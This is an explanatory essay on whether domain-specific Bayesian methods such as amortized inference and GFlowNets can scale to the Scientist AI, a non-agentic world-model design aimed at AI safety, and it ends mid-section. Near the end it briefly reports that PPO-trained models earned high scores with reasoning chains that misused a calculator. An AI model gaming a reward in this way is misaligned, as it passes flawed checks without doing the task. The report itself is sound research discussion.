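# Whether techniques from domain-specific Bayesian models transfer to a general question-answering world model

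## What narrow Bayesian models do and what the Scientist AI would have to do

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that assigns a probability to each candidate explanation and raises or lowers it as new data come in. Scientists use it mostly within single domains. For example, biologists use it to work out which proteins in a cell act on which, and astronomers use it to estimate the masses of two colliding black holes. A *narrow model* uses Bayesian inference to answer one family of questions. Experts build it by hand and do much of the work before any data come in.

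The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, want a system, the *Scientist AI*, that reasons the same way about any question in ordinary language. It would form theories to explain its observations, weigh those theories against each other and answer each question with a probability. It would have no goals of its own. Much of its machinery would come from narrow models, so it matters what experts normally have to supply when they set that machinery up.

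### Bayes' rule with two theories

Suppose someone asks whether an action will cause harm, and only two theories, A and B, could account for the observations. Each theory has a *prior*, its weight before the data are considered. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which set out the Scientist AI, the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to state the theory in a chosen language. If each extra bit halves the prior, and A takes 10 bits while B takes 13, the prior favours A by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1.

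The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability it gives to the data that actually came in. Say this is 0.02 for A and 0.08 for B, so that the data favour B by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers:

posterior weight of a theory ∝ prior × likelihood

A gets 8 × 1 = 8 and B gets 1 × 4 = 4. Dividing each by the total of 12 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data: 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

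Now for the question about harm. If A is right, the action causes harm with probability 0.1; if B is right, with probability 0.7. The *posterior predictive* averages these answers, each weighted by the posterior of its theory:

P(harm | data) = 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.3

Neither theory alone gives 0.3. A learner that kept only the more probable theory would answer 0.1, and one that kept only the theory that best fit the data would pick B and answer 0.7. Bengio and colleagues object to both methods, because ordinary training often produces a network that uses only one explanation when several fit the data equally well. If A and B had ended up equally probable, the correct answer would have been 0.4.

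B's three extra bits reduce its prior odds by a factor of 8, but better predictions can make up for this. A second batch of data that favoured B by another 4 to 1 would turn the odds to 2 to 1 for B and raise the answer to 0.5.

This arithmetic is easy with two theories, but the total requires adding up the scores of every possible theory. There are about 10^30 different strings of 100 bits, so nobody can score every theory of even that modest length. Questions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is fairly easy to estimate how probable wet grass is when it rains, but much harder to estimate how probable rain is when the grass is wet, because the calculation has to include snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other way for grass to get wet.

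*Amortized inference* gets around this by training a neural network once, on many examples, to produce approximate posteriors or predictions directly. Most of the computation happens during training, and each later query needs only a quick run of the network. One family of such methods, generative flow networks (GFlowNets), builds a theory piece by piece and aims to produce each theory with a frequency that matches its posterior probability. The older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from theory to theory in small steps. It can be slow and inaccurate when the good theories lie far apart, which is why the 2025 design relies on trained networks instead.

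### What experts fix in a narrow model

Karen Sachs and colleagues published a well-known narrow model in *Science* in 2005. They wanted to know how signalling molecules inside human immune cells act on one another. Before the computer could weigh a single theory, a model of this type needed five things from its makers:

- The variables. Sachs and colleagues chose eleven proteins and lipids and measured them with fluorescent antibodies in thousands of single cells. They then sorted each reading into low, medium or high.
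- The space of theories. A theory is a graph in which an arrow from one molecule to another stands for a direct influence, and no path of arrows may lead back to its start. Eleven molecules allow about 3 × 10^22 such graphs.
- The prior, a rule that spreads weight over the graphs. Common choices in this family of models are an even spread or a fixed penalty for each arrow.
- The likelihood. The level of each molecule depends on the levels of its direct causes through a table of probabilities. Under standard assumptions a formula then gives the probability of the whole dataset for any graph.
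- The queries. The model can be asked whether an arrow runs from one molecule to another, or what should happen to one when a drug blocks another.

The model indicated that the protein Erk influences the protein Akt, and the team confirmed this by suppressing Erk in living cells.

The five choices depend on each other. Real signalling pathways contain feedback loops, and biologists knew that when they ruled loops out. This made the model less realistic but the score computable, because without loops the likelihood splits into one factor per molecule. Changing one arrow then changes only one factor, so comparing two similar graphs takes very little computation.

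Amortized inference relies on that score. Summing over all 3 × 10^22 graphs may be infeasible, but a computer can calculate prior times likelihood exactly for any single graph, so there is always a correct number to train a network against. Where no formula exists, a simulator can often be used instead. An epidemiologist who cannot write down the likelihood of an outbreak can still simulate thousands of outbreaks with known infection rates and train a network to recover the rates, a technique called simulation-based inference. In both cases, someone has specified how a theory produces data.

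### The 2025 design: a world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design has two parts. The *world model* takes in observations and proposes theories in proportion to their posterior weight. Each proposal is a piece of a causal model that lists some statements about the world, gives them values, and specifies which ones directly cause which. The statements may be in natural or formal language. The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question, its context, and a candidate answer, and returns the probability of the answer averaged over the theories.

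Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because they think describing how the world works is far simpler than answering questions about it. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on any number of games generated from those rules. The world model would similarly generate synthetic examples to train the inference machine. Real data would only have to be rich enough to identify the right theories, and after that the limit would be computing power.

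Go is an easy case, though, because people already knew the rules. According to the same paper, systems of this type have generally done less well when they had to learn the world model from data, and the Scientist AI would have to learn nearly all of its world model that way. As a stopgap, the plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to propose explanations and estimate the risk of harm. The long-term plan is to train a model from scratch on the Bayesian objective.

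The design differs most from the cell model in how it obtains the likelihood. No formula gives the probability of ten years of newspapers under a theory of inflation. The theory and the newspapers each describe only some aspects of the world, so the calculation has to sum over everything they leave out. Bengio and colleagues propose that the inference machine estimate the likelihood. This is circular, because the world model weighs theories by likelihoods from the inference machine, which is trained on theories from the world model.

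The authors expect that, as a result, the machine will tend to underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to apply, and those theories will lose weight. They regard this as partly useful, since it would explain why chemists work with chemical theories and do not derive every molecule from quantum physics. But it can also distort an answer. Suppose B in the example above is such a theory, and the machine puts its likelihood at 0.04 instead of the correct 0.08. The posterior becomes 4 to 1 for A, and the probability of harm drops from 0.3 to 0.22. In the cell model, checking the estimate against the formula would reveal this error at once, but here there is no formula to check against.

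### The 2026 Predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) recasts the system around a single component, the *Predictor*, which takes a statement, with or without context, and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model computes how likely words are to come next, so it can give a high probability to a false sentence that many people repeat.

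The mathematics treats every valid statement as the name of a variable that is either true or false. "Hello!" is not a valid statement; "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. A theory is a causal model over all these variables. Nobody could write such a model out as a list, so the paper treats it as a program: given any statement, the program returns its direct causes and the rule by which they, together with some random noise, make it true or false. The dataset consists of statements observed to be true. The target of training is again the posterior predictive, which Bengio and colleagues write as

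P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior, D_n the dataset of n observations, x the context and y the statement in question. They require a training objective whose only minimum is this posterior.

Ordinary text is not reliably true, so the data go through a step called *contextualization*. This step records direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a "communication act", a report that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward enters the dataset as a claim the society made in 2025, a record that is true even if the claim is false. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the similar example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves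 around the Earth, even though it does not.

The idea is older than the name. The 2025 paper separated "someone wrote X" from "X is true", and in a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called the step a "truthification pipeline".

Marking text in this way does not by itself show which claims are true. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that on most subjects people care about, the data contain only what people have said, and people contradict each other. The 2026 design therefore adds the *Explainer*, a second trained component, which proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When the record is "this author wrote X", the Explainer's proposals must include "X is true". The Predictor must then assign a probability to X itself, even in fields where no record states a fact directly. If a thousand websites say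 that the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be a community with a shared false belief, and the probability of a flat Earth need not change.

This depends on the factual form keeping its intended meaning in fields where it rarely appears in the training data. Bengio and colleagues treat that as a premise that any implementation would have to test. When asked after the 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio raised a version of the same concern, that the meaning of an unobserved statement might drift during training. He said there were arguments that it should not, but he could not rule it out.

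### Which of the five items remain open

| Item | Cell-signalling model | 2025 design | 2026 Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Eleven molecules, each tied to a laboratory measurement | Open: the world model names them as it writes theories | One for every valid statement; what the unobserved ones mean is left to training |
| Space of theories | Graphs without loops | Causal models of any length; the language for writing them is open | Programs that give the causes of every statement; the paper requires that at least one be correct |
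| Prior | A simple rule over graphs | Shorter is better, once someone has chosen the language | Open: broad and neutral, with a preference for brevity as an example |
| Likelihood or simulator | An exact formula | Open: the inference machine estimates it | Implied by each program, but far too costly to compute exactly; a network has to approximate the result |
| Queries | Arrows, and the effects of blocking a molecule | Any question and answer in language | Any pair of statements up to a length limit |

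The variables in the two systems differ greatly in how they get their meaning, which the row on variables doesn't show. In the cell model, "Erk" means whatever the antibody for Erk picks up, and the model's makers can check it. In the Scientist AI, a variable gets its meaning from the text that names it. This lets the system accept questions about things it has never observed, but it also means that no measurement keeps the variable's meaning fixed. The 2026 paper defines its variables more fully than the 2025 one, but it leaves part of that work to contextualization, for which it lists requirements without giving a finished algorithm.

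Leaving the prior open also matters in practice, because the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. Another language might state B in 10 bits and A in 13, which would raise the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.68 on the same data. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it unanswered. More data would shrink the gap between the two answers, but data tend to be scarce for the hardest questions about harm.

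A given prior, dataset and class of theories determine exactly one correct posterior, and both designs have the advantage that more computation should bring the network closer to it. But more computation does not correct a badly chosen prior or supply a missing theory, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that its target can be wrong for such reasons.

As of 2026, the project is still at an early stage. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that April, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether LawZero could soon train a rough first version that puts probabilities on statements. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan, but that the mathematics would probably not apply because this version would not meet all the conditions. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

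Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the gap between narrow models and the Scientist AI in their 2025 paper. Neural networks had learned to generate causal models and sample them roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, but researchers had tried this only on theories from single domains, short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write out. They conclude that "it remains to be shown how these methods can be scaled further".

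Size is only part of the obstacle. The theories in those experiments were short, but like the graphs of the cell model, they also came with variables that someone had chosen and a score that a computer could calculate. A graph of a thousand molecules would be a bigger problem of the same kind, and more computation might solve it. But a theory in plain English about why a bank failed has no score until a person or a network supplies one, and it is far from obvious that a method that depends on the score can also produce it.

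## Four views on what carries over

Researchers take roughly four positions on whether the techniques transfer. Bengio and LawZero hold the *transfer view*, that the narrow techniques will scale up once ordinary language supplies the variables. The *domain-structure view*, which draws on critics of the Scientist AI and on statisticians who study misspecified models, is that the techniques work because experts supplied structure that a general system lacks. Proponents of the *direct-training view* expect large models to learn whatever is useful in Bayesian inference from ordinary training. Cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman defend the *model-writing view*, that a general model should write a small Bayesian model for each question and leave the calculations to standard inference software. The positions overlap, and Bengio's plan borrows from the last two.

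### The transfer view: a short theory and unlimited practice

The transfer view builds on the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large neural network. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues stress the source of such a network's training games. A program that only imitates expert games can at best play like the experts. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became stronger than any human because it could also train on games generated from the rules, including positions that experts rarely reach.

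They make the same point about physics. The basic equations take very few bits to state, and a few well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them. Predicting how a large molecule behaves is far harder. The usual tools are simulations that take a lot of computation or large networks that need a lot of data, though the equations can generate that data.

This is a claim about how many observations a learner needs. A theory that takes L bits to write down is one of 2^L candidates. If every observation rules out half of the remaining candidates, L observations are enough to find it. If the rules of Go fit on a page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, then in the ideal case 24,000 yes-or-no observations would identify them, even though the game has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. Real observations are less informative, and finding the theory that fits them can take enormous computation.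 Needing less data can still help, because a developer can buy more computation but good data may not exist.

*Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, an earlier blog post by Bengio and Hu, has a version of the argument that explains why the two parts should be separate networks. They think the world model has to stay compact because a large network would overfit the limited real data. The inference machine should be as large as possible, and it can be, because the world model can check its answers to any number of invented questions. For a question about how to make fluffy brioche, training would reward an answer that agrees with everything the world model contains about baking. A language model has to do both jobs with one network, which Bengio and Hu call its Achilles' heel. They also doubted that further scaling would make language models reliable. Models have improved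 a great deal since then, but the argument about data does not depend on that forecast.

The transfer view also includes Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that computing power, not the supply of data, limits how good the Scientist AI's networks can get. A network that imitates human answers stops improving when the answers run out, but the Scientist AI's networks would train against a score instead. A network proposes a theory, and training compares the probability it gave the theory with the theory's prior times likelihood. The error reaches zero only when the two are proportional for every theory.

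That conclusion requires a score that somebody can compute and training that succeeds. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior, and they derive several results about accuracy from that assumption. They leave the question of how much error would remain at a given computing budget to future work.

### Language in place of measured variables

On the transfer view, something still has to replace the antibodies that tied "Erk" to a protein. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* explains that a variable in a classical graphical model gets its meaning from training examples in which it takes one value or another. The Scientist AI has only the text that names the variable, and short texts can describe exponentially many properties, so most of them will never appear in the data. Bengio expects the network to handle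 the rest much as language models already handle new sentences. For example, someone who knows what "the bank concealed its losses" means, and what a hospital is, can understand "the hospital concealed its losses" without having seen a case.

Understanding a sentence does not guarantee attaching the right fact to it. The 2026 paper's argument for this second step is based on compression. The same words name a hidden fact and appear in people's claims about it, so one shared meaning is the most compact way to account for both. For example, the fact that a compound has a certain property can help explain what many people wrote about it. If the network gave the phrase a private meaning, that meaning might fit some of the records by luck, but it would tend to fail on paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing the network's answers to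 "X is true" and "someone claimed X", and by querying it in fields where the training data contain almost nothing but claims.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin said that a network might learn from mathematics and the hard sciences what a verified fact looks like, but he could imagine this either working well in psychology or failing completely. Bengio replied that the theorems mainly teach the network the form of a statement about reality, and that whether a given theorem is true hardly matters to a question about people. If the network had learned too little about psychology, its probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1, which is what a cautious user wants.

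The reply works for a network whose probabilities reflect what it doesn't know, but not for one that has learned a slightly wrong meaning for "the patient consented" and confidently answers a similar question instead. The 2026 paper requires an accurate Predictor to express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty, but it assumes without proof that training will produce this behaviour.

### The domain-structure view: what the experts put in

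No learning method works without assumptions. Suppose a learner has seen the outcomes of nine patients and must predict the tenth. For every possible world in which the tenth patient recovers, there is another that matches it on the first nine but in which the tenth does not recover. If all these worlds are equally likely, every learner has a 50% chance of being right. David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, known as a "no free lunch" theorem, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A learner can beat chance only by favouring some worlds over others, and in a narrow model the expert knows which ones to favour.

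Bengio's prior favours worlds with short descriptions. That answers Wolpert, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so the question becomes which language to use. Bengio and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough between theories.

Statisticians have studied *misspecification*, in which every theory in the set is wrong. Suppose half of all patients recover on a drug, but the model allows only two theories, either that 40% recover or that 70% do. With equal priors, the model starts by predicting 55%, which is 5 points off. Now 100 patients take the drug and 50 recover. One recovery together with one failure has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the first theory and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under the second, so the whole trial favours the first theory by (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 800 to 1. The model now assigns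 almost all its probability to a false theory, and its prediction drops to about 40%, which increases the error from 5 points to 10.

A statistician could catch this by simulating the model. If the 40% theory were right, about 40 out of 100 patients would recover, give or take 5, so 50 is already suspicious, and 500 out of 1,000 would rule the theory out. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), argue that good Bayesian work depends more on such checks than on the posterior weights of rival models, since usually all of the models are false. Collecting more data doesn't replace these checks. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that when a regression model makes a wrong assumption about noise, a larger sample can shift the posterior towards worse and more complicated models.

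Supporters of the transfer view can answer the drug example by allowing more than two theories. Bengio and colleagues would put no limit on the length of a theory, so "50% recover" would be in the set. But answering questions about all of science and society requires a correct theory of far more than one drug. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio assumed that the set would include a correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive by combining pieces of existing theories. The second assumption is much weaker. If the set holds only the best theory a human could conceive, and that theory is wrong, the system could have the same problem as the drug model.

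*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* is a critical note on a bound that Bengio and collaborators derived for the probability of harm. It asks whether anyone can enforce the condition such a guarantee depends on without assuming what the guarantee was meant to establish. This is hard to answer when the condition is that the set of theories contains a correct one. A biologist can at least list the molecules that a model of a cell leaves out, but nobody can go through the programs that describe the whole world to see whether one of them is right.

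Expert priors matter most when data are thin, as they tend to be for questions about catastrophic harm. Suppose doctors test 300 people for a rare disease and find no cases. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives the next person a 1 in 302 chance of having it. A prior based on similar diseases, with an average rate of 1 in 10,000, can lower that to about 1 in 10,300, a factor of 34 from the same data.

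Critics of the Scientist AI have added that questions in ordinary language can be ambiguous. "Will the economy do well next year?" has no single correct probability until someone defines "do well". Bengio holds that competing readings should pull the answer away from 0 and 1, which is reasonable for a safety filter but less useful for a scientist who wants an answer. Critics also object that a correlation between two variables fits several causal explanations equally well, and only an intervention or a further assumption can decide between them. A cell biologist can block a molecule and observe the result, but the Predictor would have to rely on reports of what other people did and saw, so it might represent human beliefs about causes well but have little ability to go beyond them.

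*Against strong bayesianism* disputes that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality that should guide thinking about general AI, but it explicitly does not dispute Bayesian statistical methods. On the domain-structure view, the success of those methods is weak evidence that Bayesianism defines such an ideal.

### The direct-training view: learning it without being told

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern he sees across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then progress slows, and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge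 of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only general methods of search and learning, and let the system discover the rest.

Sutton also uses Go as an example, but he emphasizes the decades of human strategy that turned out to be unnecessary, while Bengio emphasizes the rules that generated the practice games. DeepMind's later program MuZero somewhat strengthens Sutton's case, since it matched its predecessor at Go without being given the rules to plan with. But MuZero still practised in a Go simulator that enforced the rules and determined the winner. No such simulator exists for bank failures, and Sutton does not explain in his essay where one would come from.

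The essay isn't about Bayesian inference, so the direct-training view needs a reason to think that ordinary training would produce any. In the drug-trial example, suppose that 40% of patients recover in half of the trials and 70% recover in the other half. A network trains on thousands of trial records and learns only to predict the next patient's outcome. Among records that begin with a recovery, the share that continue with a second one is (0.4² + 0.7²)/(0.4 + 0.7), or 59%. To minimize its error, the network has to output 0.59 after a first recovery, which is the posterior predictive probability. Its training included no explicit prior and no information that there were two drugs. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that a language model has to infer what kind of document it has been given to predict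 the next word.

General models also reason well in fields where experts once built specialized models by hand. In 2024, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues reported in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* that OpenAI's o1-preview beat physicians on several tests of diagnosis and treatment planning. It had no explicit model of the diseases and computed no explicit posterior. But a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a good probability estimate, and o1-preview estimated probabilities no better than the older GPT-4.

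Bengio accepts part of this view. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he agreed completely with Wiblin's suggestion that current models already represent what is true because that helps them predict. He disagrees about whether users can get at that knowledge by asking. The network in the drug example learned the posterior for the records it was given, and a language model likewise learns what people tend to write. Bengio argues that a user who asks a language model a question gets what a person would say, which is why the Predictor has a separate form for factual statements.

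Bengio also wants to keep the benefits of scale. Bengio and Hu warned against building in knowledge at the expense of scalability, and the Scientist AI would use the same architectures and raw text as current models, but with a different objective and a different presentation of the data. It is debatable whether this counts as the hand-built structure Sutton warns about or the general methods Sutton recommends. Wiblin also asked why the leading companies weren't pursuing the new objective if it would make models more capable. Bengio said that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to current methods, and that they had not yet seen the mathematics. These explanations may be true, but they are not evidence that the objective works.

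The two views make different predictions about coherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks whether current frontier models, without LawZero's training, already obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

where the sum runs over a set of possible explanations z, exactly one of which is true. A model can answer a question about X directly, or it can give the probability of each explanation and of X under each, and the two routes should agree. If they don't, the answer depends on how someone happened to break the question down. Earlier work had found language models breaking even simpler rules, such as the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. If ordinary training removes such failures by itself, a special objective has less to add.

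### The model-writing view: a new small model for each question

Tenenbaum, Goodman and their collaborators began by asking how people reason coherently about unfamiliar situations. Someone watching a new sport can make sensible guesses about who is strong, who is tired and who will win next. These guesses draw on very broad knowledge, yet they are roughly consistent with Bayes' rule. A complete model of the world would be far too large to reason with, and the viewer has no ready-made model of that sport. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, propose that people build a small model on the spot from whatever seems relevant and use it to reason.

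Machines could do the same. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Wong, Gabriel Grand, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues use a language model to translate sentences into a *probabilistic program*, which is code that describes how chance and causes produce an outcome. Standard inference software then computes the posterior. The language model supplies broad but shallow knowledge, including which causes matter for which events, and the inference software gets the arithmetic right.

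Take a question about a bank: depositors have rushed to withdraw their money, so was the bank hiding losses? A language model might write a program in which 20% of such banks hide losses, a run occurs at half of the banks that do, and a run occurs at 5% of the others. The inference is then exact:

P(hidden losses | run) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

Within this program, a computer can calculate a score for the theory about the bank. The program's assumptions are also written out, so a banker can read them and object. The banker might point out that the program leaves out false rumours on social media, and that a sound bank faces a run 20% of the time. With that change, the answer falls to 0.38. More computation would not have revealed the problem, because the software had already solved the wrong model perfectly. The domain-structure view thus applies again to every program,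 with a language model in the expert's place.

Bengio's plan resembles the model-writing systems. The 2025 paper observes that language models may be well suited to proposing explanations, since people often write about causes and reasons. The 2026 Explainer would propose statements for each question, and could propose a causal graph over them. The main difference is that in the model-writing systems the program contains the numbers, while in the Scientist AI the Predictor supplies the probability of every statement the Explainer proposes.

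### Where the views part

| | Transfer | Domain structure | Direct training | Model writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the score? | A trained network estimates it | An expert, through a formula or simulator | Nobody; the model only has to predict or solve tasks well | A program that the general model writes |
| Where do the training problems come from? | Largely from the system's own theories | From a simulator that experts trust | From existing text and tasks | From the general model's ordinary training |
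| What sets the prior? | A broad preference for short theories | Knowledge of the field | The mix of training data and the network itself | Numbers and rules in each program |
| What are the variables? | Statements whose meaning the network learns | Quantities that someone can measure | Whatever the network represents internally | A few named quantities chosen for the question |
| How can anyone check calibration? | Coherence tests and known outcomes | Simulated cases with known answers | Known outcomes | Simulation within each program, and known outcomes |

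The rows are connected. For example, a system that generates its own training problems also reproduces its own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues call one result "false treasures," meaning excellent solutions that exist only in the flawed world model a learner trained on. They propose keeping many theories, so that the simulations disagree wherever the evidence is weak. That should help when the theories make different mistakes, but if they all leave out the same cause, the simulations will agree and still be wrong.

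A shared test looks most feasible for calibration, since all four kinds of system can produce probabilities for events whose outcomes people later learn. But outcomes arrive slowly, and for the worst harms there should be almost none. Coherence is much quicker to test, but it is a weaker check. In the earlier example with theories A and B, an underestimated likelihood lowered the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.22. The wrong answer still passes the coherence test, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. The test can detect contradictions between a system's answers, but not a consistent error in the score.

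## Sampling theories in proportion to their probability

Training a GFlowNet requires a rule that gives every finished object a positive score. The network learns to produce objects with frequencies proportional to their scores. In a narrow model, the score is prior times likelihood, so a well-trained network samples theories from the posterior. Researchers have since used this kind of training on language models with up to 235 billion parameters. This supports the view that the techniques transfer, but the scores in those experiments were much easier to obtain than the score the Scientist AI needs.

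### How a score becomes a sampler

Suppose the grass is wet and three theories could explain it. Rain has a score of 5, a sprinkler has 2, and a burst pipe has 1. The normalizer Z is the sum of the scores, 8, so the probabilities are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

The network builds a theory through a series of choices. Here it might first choose between rain and plumbing as the source of the water, and then, for plumbing, between the sprinkler and the pipe. The word "flow" in the name comes from picturing these choices as water in a branching channel. If 8 litres enter, five flow towards rain and three towards plumbing, where two go to the sprinkler and one to the pipe. The network should therefore choose plumbing with probability 3/8 and then the sprinkler with probability 2/3, which gives the sprinkler theory a probability of 3/8 × 2/3 = 0.25.

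Training has to find these probabilities without knowing that Z is 8, because real problems have too many theories to add up. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a loss (a measure of error that training tries to reduce) that has become a standard choice. The network keeps its own estimate of Z, and every theory should satisfy

Z × P(theory) = score

where P(theory) multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that led to the theory. The loss is the squared gap between the two sides on a logarithmic scale:

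loss = (log Z + log P(theory) − log score)²

An untrained network might make every choice with probability 1/2 and start with Z = 4. For rain, the left side is 4 × 0.5 = 2 when it should be 5, a loss of 0.84. For the sprinkler, it is 1 when it should be 2, a loss of 0.48. The burst pipe happens to have no loss. Training then adjusts both Z and the choices. All three losses can reach zero only at the correct answer, because the three probabilities sum to 1, so adding the equations gives Z = 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.

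Some objects need an extra factor. A network can add the three arrows of a causal graph in six different orders, and the graph would come up too often if each order counted in full. The complete rule therefore includes a backward probability, which divides the score among the routes:

Z × P_forward(route) = score × P_backward(route)

*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that the loss still has a single best solution for any fixed choice of backward probabilities. A text written from left to right can be built in only one way, so its backward probability is 1. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, used GFlowNets to sample causal graphs.

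Earlier losses compared neighbouring steps, so it took many updates for the reward from a good theory to affect the first choices made in building it. Trajectory balance adjusts all the choices at once, although its training signal can be noisier.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a network to earn the highest possible reward, so the network would output rain as the explanation every time. But someone deciding whether to call a plumber needs to know there is also a 1 in 8 chance of a burst pipe.

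### The first transfer to language models

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, a team that included Bengio, treated a model's chain of reasoning as a hidden variable. Given a question and its answer, the posterior of a chain is

P(chain | question, answer) ∝ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

The first factor on the right acts as a prior and the second as a likelihood. A language model can compute both for any given chain in one pass over the text, but there are too many possible chains to sum over. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model with a GFlowNet loss to generate chains in proportion to the product of the two factors. They used versions of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which are small by current standards.

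They began by having GPT-J generate random whole numbers up to 100, a task whose correct distribution is known to be even. GPT-J strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning taught it to produce valid numbers but didn't remove the skew, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the mismatch with an even distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

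The harder tasks had no known distribution, so the team measured the quality of the output. In one task, the model wrote the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated these sentences 3.4 on average after GFlowNet training and 2.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on examples. In another, the model decided whether a sentence from a film review stated a fact or an opinion. With 10 labelled examples, accuracy was 71.4% after GFlowNet training and 64.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, but with 50, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%.

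The largest gains came in arithmetic. The model had to plan how to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepted only two at a time. The training problems contained three or four numbers.

| Accuracy | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

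PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, failed by finding high-scoring chains that did not use the calculator correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-J, whose scores did not separate good chains from bad ones. A GFlowNet spreads its probability over many chains, so a few bad ones with high scores do less damage. But it is trained on the same flawed scores, and even a perfectly trained one would sample bad chains in proportion to the scores GPT-J gives them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it does not correct the model's miscalibration.

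The score in this experiment came from a fixed copy of GPT-J, so it was stable and took little compute. But it measured probability under GPT-J, whereas the Scientist AI is supposed to estimate what is true.

Later work has moved the reasoning from words into a model's internal states. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes long reasoning. The method improved average accuracy by 9.5% over strong methods of the same kind, with 27.2% less reasoning. *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) found that drawing more samples made at least one correct answer more likely. On school mathematics problems, though, its one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34.1% correctly, compared with 50.1% for a rival method that follows a single path. Both methods need the correct answers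 during training to compute their scores.

### Large models and a normalizer made of noise

*FlowRL* (2025) applied trajectory balance to training reasoning models. On mathematics benchmarks, it reported average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and 5.1% over PPO. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) examined why the method broke down on larger models.

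Both systems start from a pretrained model and a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on computer code. Apart from a correction for length, the target is

P(response) ∝ P_pretrained(response) × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. At GFlowRL's default of 8, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by about 3,000. If the pretrained model solves a problem 1% of the time, this formula raises the share of correct responses to about 97%, while different correct solutions keep their relative frequencies.

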